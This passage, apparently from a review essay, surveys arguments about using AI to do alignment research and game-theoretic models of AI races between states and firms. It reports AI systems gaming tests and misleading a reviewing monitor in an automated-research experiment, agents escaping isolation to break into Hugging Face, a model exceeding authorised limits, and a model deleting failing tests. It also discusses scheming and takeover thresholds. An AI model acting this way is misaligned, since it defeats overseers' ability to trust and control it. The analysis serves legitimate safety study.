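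Developers could also limit a model's knowledge or what it is allowed to do. They might train it to write the code that a particular programmer would write, rather than whatever code best achieves some goal, which leaves less room for strange and dangerous solutions. They might build a model whose goals extend only a few hours ahead, or one that understands alignment research but not human psychology. Several limited models could work together. One might evaluate hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, while a faster one is trained to imitate its choices. Karnofsky expects models without such limits to be more powerful eventually, so this approach works only if developers hold back from using those models until they can make them safe too. So far the market has favored agents that pursue a goal for hours or days by whatever means they find.

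People who can't judge AIs' work directly could have the AIs criticize one another and check only simple facts themselves. In "Success without dignity", Karnofsky suggests training AI "watchdogs" to argue that another AI is dangerous. People would investigate a random sample of the warnings in depth and reward the watchdogs whose warnings held up. This works only if at least some of the AIs compete rather than collude, and copies of the same model are the most likely to collude.

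Karnofsky doesn't claim to know the overall odds of AI takeover, but he has little sympathy for anyone who confidently puts them below 10% or above 90%. He also thinks most of these hopes look much more promising if AI projects move cautiously than if they race.

### How long people would have near-human AI

Using AI to make AI safe takes time, and the time available is the period between the first AIs that are really useful for this work and the first that could overpower everyone. In *The Problem*, MIRI claims that once AI can do a task at all, it becomes far better than people at it immediately or very soon after. If that holds for research and strategy, there is almost no such period.

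Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in the comments. A defender of the essay's broader point conceded that chess programs took about 40 years to go from human-comparable to seriously superhuman play, and that Go programs took about eight years to get there from playing at all. But the defender argued that the change can be abrupt in practice. Once a program recognizes dogs in photographs as accurately as a careful person, there is no reason to pay a person to do it, since the program is also cheaper, faster and never bored.

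Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, argued that the danger will be far more obvious to everyone if AIs roughly as good as human professionals exist for several years before superintelligence. Researchers could also study misalignment in those AIs, use them for research, and rely on them for jobs that they wouldn't entrust to a superintelligence. He said that a three-year period with such AIs would make takeover look about three times less likely. This is his personal judgment, and he still put the overall risk at about 35%.

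Greenblatt showed how much work might fit into even a short period. He supposed that a company's AIs matched or beat top human experts, thought 50 times as fast as a person, and supplied about three million years of labor per calendar year, which amounts to 60,000 workers. If the company assigned 20% of them to alignment, each of those 12,000 would do more than eight years of work in two months and 25 years in six. They would have little computing power per year of labor, so experiments would lag behind, but purely theoretical work could go on for as long as it needed.

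The calculation assumes AIs that try hard to do good alignment research even when nobody can check the result. Greenblatt thought an AI company probably wouldn't produce such AIs by default, but plausibly would with modest additional effort. He gave about a 60% chance that AIs wouldn't scheme against their developers until some time after they had surpassed top experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would hold, that people would have a decent amount of time, and that handing over the work would go well.

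Someone at MIRI who had worked on the essay replied that Greenblatt was assuming much of the solution. Techniques that work on current models might fail on a model capable enough to do original research unsupervised. The MIRI contributor also saw no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as capability research, and doubted that having several hopeful scenarios offers much more protection than having one, because they might all fail for the same reasons.

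Yudkowsky denied that a longer period removes the problem of the first critical try. If two dozen things changed as AIs became dangerous, and researchers noticed early signs of twelve and foresaw six more, the other six would still surprise them. He also doubted that two-thirds of their solutions would work when it mattered, and thought two-thirds wouldn't be enough anyway.

Shlegeris agreed that no plan can eliminate this risk, but said that Yudkowsky had only shown that the lessons might fail to carry over, when his conclusion requires that they probably will. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. Shlegeris distinguished the point at which AIs start wanting to take over from the point at which they become able to. Let W and T be the levels of capability at which these happen, and let r be the rate at which capability rises. The time between them is

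|W − T| / r.

If AIs become able to take over well before they want to, people can use the time in between to get help from extremely capable AIs that aren't plotting against them. If AIs want to take over well before they are able to, researchers will have time to study the problem in AIs that would fail if they tried, and that are probably still bad at hiding their intentions. The worst case is that the two points are close together, or that progress is very fast. A three-year gap would shrink to less than four months if progress became ten times as fast, which could happen once AI does most AI research.

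This is a better argument than the comparison with machines, because it explains how experience with weaker AIs could apply to stronger ones. But it assumes that wanting to take over is a single trait that appears once and that researchers can learn to remove. If each new generation found new reasons to seek power, success with one generation would be weaker evidence about the next.

Nobody knows how long it will take to get from AGI to an AI that could, if given its own laboratories and factories, produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that it takes less than two years, 50% less than ten, and 75% less than fifty. One reason to expect a long delay is that AIs have very uneven skills. An AI may beat experts because it is far better than they are in some ways while still making idiotic mistakes in others,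 and real genius requires being good at many skills at once.

METR's measurements suggest a tighter schedule for the start of the period. If models can now do tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, in around 20 months. These would still be tasks with checkable answers. A slower transition would also help outside research because, as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out, it gives institutions more warning and lets them respond to problems as they emerge.

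### AI systems as alignment researchers

Some of the help that Karnofsky and Greenblatt hoped for now exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as automated researchers to work on ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. These included agreeing with users' false beliefs, lying under pressure, obeying disguised harmful requests, grabbing power for no good reason, and gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted.

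Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw how it scored, and tried again. They could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a more capable model. An AI monitor inspected their code before each run.

For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

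(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The researchers had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks for the same problem. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. This discouraged methods that exploited a quirk of one test. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

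For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements mostly carried over to longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers optimized for just one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

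Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven problems, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Starting them off with a human idea didn't improve their results. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

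The setup of the comparison favored the automated researchers, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as direct. The humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed. The automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best. This also inflates their score somewhat, because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. The experiment shows that automated researchers can search very cheaply through possible fixes once somebody has defined the problem and built good tests, but not that they have better research judgment than people.

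A smaller experiment came closer to Karnofsky's last step, in which AIs help to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks in the main experiment. The capability gap was also tiny, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

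Monitoring caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the researcher resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In some, it built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a winner. But they warn that these researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% excludes any cheating that monitoring missed.

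People already understood all ten problems well enough to test for them, and Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The most worrying failures may be new, very rare, or visible only in tasks that take days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. They therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The MIRI contributor has a similar worry, but Chen and colleagues hold theirs despite their own encouraging results. They also did not test whether their fixes still work after extensive further reinforcement learning, which is how companies make models more capable.

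### The incidents of 2026

Outside such experiments, AI companies have had trouble controlling their most capable systems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a test of hacking ability cooperated to break into Hugging Face's computers. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has since said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. It then shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

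Someone who shares Karnofsky's outlook can find this encouraging. The agents did real damage but came nowhere near threatening humanity. Investigators worked out what had happened, and OpenAI put more effort into safety, paused some of its training, and caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in testing before the public could use it. In Shlegeris's terms, AIs are misbehaving well before they can take over, which gives researchers real misbehavior to study. The agents' apparent motive also fits a fairly ordinary explanation: training that rewards high scores produces models that go to great lengths to get them. Reward hacking was one of the ten problems that the automated researchers reduced in small models.

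Yudkowsky would say that alignment methods are failing on systems much weaker than those to come. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want agents that respect limits, but it still didn't get them. After the attack, it knew exactly what kind of behavior to look for, but GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly still had trouble with limits. In his 2025 exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about a model that deleted failing software tests instead of fixing the code. He asked how many new failures people would have to see, as AIs became more capable, before they expected another one.

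On both readings, developers found these problems, but the readings differ on whether developers can fix them in a way that lasts. Shlegeris said that if developers worked on reward hacking until their methods succeeded, and then scaled up slowly, the methods would have a good chance of still working after another large increase in computing power. The events of 2026 don't refute this, because OpenAI built more capable models before it had the problem under control. They do suggest that companies in a race make less than the modest effort the hopeful argument requires.

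Better evidence would be a fix made for one generation of models that still worked, without new patches, in several stronger generations. The experiments with small models are a start. Their fixes worked on models several times as large, though those models were still far weaker than frontier systems.

Detection is less reliable than the hopeful reading suggests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. Developers also depend heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which Chen and colleagues used to catch cheating. If that reasoning becomes harder to follow as models improve, developers could see fewer incidents either because their methods are working or because they are missing more of them.

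## Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Most of the hopes in the previous section depend on developers taking time to test and repair their systems. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first may not want to give them that time. It might wish nobody were racing and still conclude that it has to race. If every government were right to reason this way, each would have good reason to reject restraint. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when this reasoning is right.

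### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

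A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds safely, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If n teams choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

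s = µ/(en).

If that is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. At this level of safety they are in equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing only its own choice.

When µ = 1, the least capable team can match a fully cautious team of the highest capability by dropping every precaution. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. The risk also falls as µ rises, because skipping precautions then has less effect on who wins.

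Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. For the two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each learns its own capability, and it is also about 67% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. This seems to count against openness between rivals, though the teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trusted one another could agree to act more safely than they would at equilibrium.

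### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is also restrained, and races only because it fears the other will. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoffs for both games, and only the order of the numbers matters.

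| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. In the trust dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 5 by also holding back and only 3 by racing, but racing is still better if the rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and neither side acting alone can move them from racing to restraint.

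The prisoner's dilemma fits the argument of those who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up that argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and rejects it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) as combining both readings in one model, despite its title.

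In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the trust dilemma by accepting an assumption of those who want to race, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear-armed power. But an AI that strong would also threaten the state that built it if the state lost control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. A state that cares most about its own survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding shared dangers such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

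Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. After these changes, racing is still never worse than restraint. They get a trust dilemma only by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks further. That may be right, but it assumes that cooperation would work well, which the payoffs alone can't show.

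### When a pause serves both states

In a May 2026 preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a pause becomes the better choice. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means halting long enough to make development completely safe, so one of the states still wins. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which is a catastrophe for both.

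A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C can be any size, because human extinction might be far worse than victory is good.

Who wins depends on the capability gap Δ, which combines such things as computing power, research progress and GDP, and on technological uncertainty σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

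1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

The more capable state's chance of winning is 50% when the rivals are equal and approaches 100% as the gap in capability grows. If a state races while its rival pauses, the effect is the same as gaining 0.15 of capability.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from over 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on this scale. They also note that median forecasts for extinction are often around 5%.

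Their appendix derives the values of C at which a state should pause. Let L be the chance that the state loses when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, the state should pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

When C is low, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. When C is in a middle range, each state will pause if its rival pauses but race if its rival races, so the result depends on what they expect of each other (Trust). When C is very high, both pause (Safe Harmony). If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races to overtake it (Subversion).

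For equal rivals, the formulas give these thresholds at the three settings for which Roussel and colleagues draw charts:

| Setting | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |

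A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier because there is less to win. More uncertainty (σ) also makes pausing easier because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. σ measures how much luck matters in the race. The paper presents it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one of the states always builds it.

In a Subversion case, suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader still wins safely about 62% of the time, and it prefers this to a likelier win with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard would lose a mutual pause 88% of the time, so it has more to gain from racing.

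### A simplified case

An example that is not in the paper shows the logic more clearly. Two equal rivals want superintelligence. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster lowers both payoffs by C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. A state that races alone always wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of disaster.

| This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
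|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, this state should pause too as long as 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, which requires C to be at least about 2.3. The drop from defeat to disaster must therefore be at least about 2.3 times the drop from victory to defeat. If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, because the rival has already created the 15% risk and pausing would not reduce it.

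If a disaster would be less than 2.3 times as bad as defeat, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that ratio, it is a trust dilemma with two equilibria, and which one results depends on trust. People who agree about everything else in the race can therefore disagree about which dilemma it is because they disagree about this ratio.

The amount of trust needed depends on C as well. If q is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is the better choice when

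q ≥ 0.425 / (0.075 + 0.15C).

At a C of 2.3, a state has to be practically certain that its rival will pause before pausing serves its own interest. At 5, it needs to think the rival is about 52% likely to pause, and at 10, only 27%. A government that fears losing control enough could reasonably pause even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

The threshold for a stable mutual pause also changes with the winner's advantage W and the risk r that comes with racing. In general it is

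C ≥ W / (2r) − 1.

| Winner's advantage | Racing carries a 5% risk | 15% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | C of at least 9 | C of at least 2.3 | C of at least 0.7 |
| W = 0.5 | C of at least 4 | C of at least 0.7 | stable at any C |

Making AI somewhat safer can make a race more likely. If C is 5 and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable when racing carries a 15% risk of disaster but not when it carries a 5% risk. Alignment research that reduced the risk from 15% to 5% would help two states that were going to race anyway, but it could also lead two states to abandon a safe pause and accept the 5% risk.

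Under the formula, a mutual pause is stable when W/(1 + C) is no more than 2r. If the payoffs run from 0 for disaster to 1 for victory, as in the older model from *Racing to the Precipice*, W/(1 + C) equals what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A state may detest its rival and still have low enmity in this sense if it fears disaster much more than defeat.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a pause removes all the danger. If it only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, C would have to reach 8 before a mutual pause was stable, and if it didn't reduce the risk at all, no value of C would be enough. This kind of pause therefore offers little to the technical pessimist, who expects alignment to fail even with plenty of time.

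The other assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose joining the race raised the overall risk from 15% to 25% because both sides hurried more. Once C passed 3.75, a state would then do better to pause even against a racing rival, accepting defeat to keep the risk at 15%. The argument that a state must race because its rival is racing is sound only if joining adds little risk, or if defeat is nearly as bad as disaster.

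It also matters who suffers from a disaster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the risk falls on the player who develops unsafely. When players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is unsafe if the maximum risk is below about 52% and safe if it is above about 92%. Between those levels, both are possible. A high enough risk leads everyone to choose safety in this model because a safe player avoids the risk. However, a state cannot avoid the risk from another state's uncontrolled superintelligence by being careful itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can adjust their speed over time, also finds a middle range in which both racing and pacing are equilibria.

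### The case for seeking a lead

Someone can accept these models and still want their own country to be well ahead. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. An authoritarian state that built it first might use its power to make totalitarian rule permanent around the world. The same year, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

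Aschenbrenner thought a lead in AI would help the United States address safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could use part of its lead for alignment work at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In his view, a country level with its rival or behind it would risk too much by slowing down for even a few months.

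The formal models support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, so doubling the lead allows twice as much precaution. In the Subversion case above, the leader can pause while its rival races and still be more likely to win. A lead would also protect a state against a rival that broke its promises, and it wouldn't require anyone's agreement.

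Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three reasons for racing before they argue against it. Aligned AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so it would be good to have it sooner. Alignment research may depend on advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing down would also slow safety work. And once AI can greatly speed up AI research, a small lead might quickly become a large one.

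The plan requires a lead that comes from better researchers, chips or ideas. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that gets ahead by dropping its precautions falls back as soon as it restores them, so it has no lead to use for safety. The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has declared that it aims for global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this has little reason to give up any of its lead.

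### Whether winning would bring domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. AI progress may be more continuous than people who want to race often imagine, with no level that defeats the one just below it. A state with level 30 AI might easily overpower a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast even a very capable AI could produce them.

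If domination requires a large lead, the leader has to get one and keep it. Catching up is generally easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. States may also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at levels two to three on a five-level scale of security, where the highest level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that is falling badly behind could also sabotage or attack data centres.

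The strongest reply is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming before anyone can steal or sabotage the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make it harder to keep control, and a state can't dominate the world with an AI it doesn't control. That makes a controlled victory less likely but doesn't rule it out, and they don't claim that any of these considerations is conclusive.

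A government may race without being sure that winning would bring domination, but doubts about domination can still affect its decision. In the simplified case with a 15% risk, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for a stable pause from 2.3 to 0.7. The drop from defeat to disaster then needs to be only half as large for the pause to be stable.

Katzke and Futerman grant that the winner would dominate, but their objection is compatible with this one. If AI becomes powerful suddenly, the state that builds it may dominate its rivals but may also lose control of it. If AI becomes powerful gradually, control is easier, but rivals have time to keep up by building their own systems. The case for racing is strongest if progress is fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for the leader to keep control. Nobody has shown that such a pace is impossible, but the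 range of speeds that would work is narrower than the phrase "winning the race" suggests.

### What a race could cost the winner

Rendall and colleagues name three risks for a state that races: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The United States could easily bring the first on itself by racing, because a China that was not seriously racing might start in response and win.

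It isn't clear that China is racing now. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to export its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

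Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment, and the American Enterprise Institute cited the announcement to argue against calls for a ban, according to Roussel and colleagues. A government could be drawn into a race that its companies started.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. An AI's military value is harder to measure than a missile count, so two states might each think they would win a war. Superintelligence might also find hidden submarines and missile launchers, or stop incoming missiles, and a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack first. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which makes a crisis there more dangerous.

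Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid provoking its rivals only under unlikely conditions. One is that the rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. Another is that the state hides its project, which would be hard if the project needed enormous data centres. The third is that the rivals stay calm because they expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the state could lose it. This is a particular problem for the healthy lead, because a larger lead allows more safety work but also gives a rival more reason to attack before it is too late.

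Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over seemingly harmless computing. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, they add, and a visible explosion in AI capability might persuade a government to take that risk again. This is a reason to expect the danger of attack to rise toward the end of a race.

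The danger of losing control differs from the other two because no state benefits when it happens. The models assign it a fixed probability, such as 15%, but racing may increase it by taking time, money and staff away from alignment and by making it harder for rivals to share what they learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research aims to detect when a system is too dangerous to develop further, which is useless to a state that won't stop.

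Katzke and Futerman add that racing is dangerous even if the state wins and keeps control of its AI. A system that could dominate other countries would also give whoever commanded it enormous power at home. They think this power would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances, so the United States could lose the liberal democracy it was racing to protect.

### What leaders believe

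These arguments don't settle what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think nobody can be certain. They argue that racing also changes what a rival does, by convincing it that restraint would be dangerous. In the simplified case q is fixed, but in reality each state can raise or lower it. Announcing a Manhattan Project for AGI would probably lower it considerably. Inspections and penalties for cheating could raise it if states found versions they could accept.

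The quantities in the models also represent what governments believe. A government may race because it thinks superintelligence is easy to control, even if the true risk is high. It may also race because it regards foreign domination as no better than extinction. In the simplified case, that view makes C zero, so a mutual pause is unstable unless racing carries at least a 50% risk of disaster.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising, which would make a pause more attractive. They point to a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, with over 30,000 signatures, and to a poll that year in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up.

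This evidence shows growing concern, but a pause depends on how leaders weigh an AI disaster against losing the race. A voter can be worried about AI and even more worried about China. Much of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024, and US policy has since moved toward winning the race. There currently appears to be only limited room for a moratorium, according to the paper itself.

States can do some useful things without deciding whether to race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment, since no state wants its rival to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information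 about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similar help with AI could reduce the danger of a race that nobody managed to stop, though it might also make racing look safer.

The models also treat each country as a single person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers are also in contests of their own, such as the next US election. A president might gain politically from a race even if it was bad for the country. The people who expected to command the winning system might also value victory far more than their fellow citizens did, because they would hold much of the new power.

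## When competing companies can slow down together

Companies build most frontier AI, and their interests differ from those of their countries. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and a company can go bankrupt even if its country wins the race. Some writers think that this competition, together with military competition, makes disaster inevitable whoever is in charge.

### The claim that competition guarantees disaster

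The boldest version comes from a pseudonymous forum writer, A. Nobody, in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*. A. Nobody argues that safeguards make an AI more expensive or less capable, so a company that keeps them loses business to one that drops them. Governments face the same pressure from rival armies. Even under a worldwide ban, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and so do the same. None of this requires malice. One company removes a restriction to keep up with a competitor, while another gives its AI more autonomy because performance improves by 20%, and later lets the AI direct its own improvement. Anyone who refuses to take part makes way for someone less cautious. In the comments, A. Nobody adds that alignment under competitive pressure is structurally impossible, and that humanity could survive only if all such pressure ended.

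(A. Nobody wrote the essay with ChatGPT's help and quotes its praise for the logic. As a commenter noted, a chatbot's answers tend to follow the framing its user brings, so the praise counts for little.)

One objection is that companies wouldn't knowingly destroy the world, because their customers, executives and shareholders would die with everyone else. Defenders of the thesis answer that companies can cause a disaster without knowingly choosing to. Each shortcut adds only a little risk and brings benefits within the quarter, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of disaster. A company that considers its rivals more reckless can even see staying ahead as the responsible choice.

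This answer is plausible, but it implies that the race is not inevitable. If companies race because they misjudge the danger, better evidence could make them slow down. A. Nobody also makes the stronger claim that the market would force companies to keep building AGI even if every chief executive agreed it was dangerous. Testing that claim requires a model in which the competitors know exactly how dangerous the race is.

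### Two firms that know the risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time. The safety level is the amount of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. When it is above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, stays the same or rises as the gap between capability and safety widens.

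A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Both are entirely selfish, so a disaster costs them only their own future profits, discounted at rate r.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may race to some distance above the safety level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are tied, they race while below the safety level, match its speed once they reach it, pause if slightly above it, and race if far above it.

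Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety level, and count their current profit as 1 a year. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), and all their future profits are worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ has the same effect as extra discounting, so racing is worth

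R = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises with the gap, λ is the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, companies do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together once the effective hazard reaches 0.10. If time is measured in years (the model has no set unit), that hazard means nearly a 10% chance of disaster in each year of racing.

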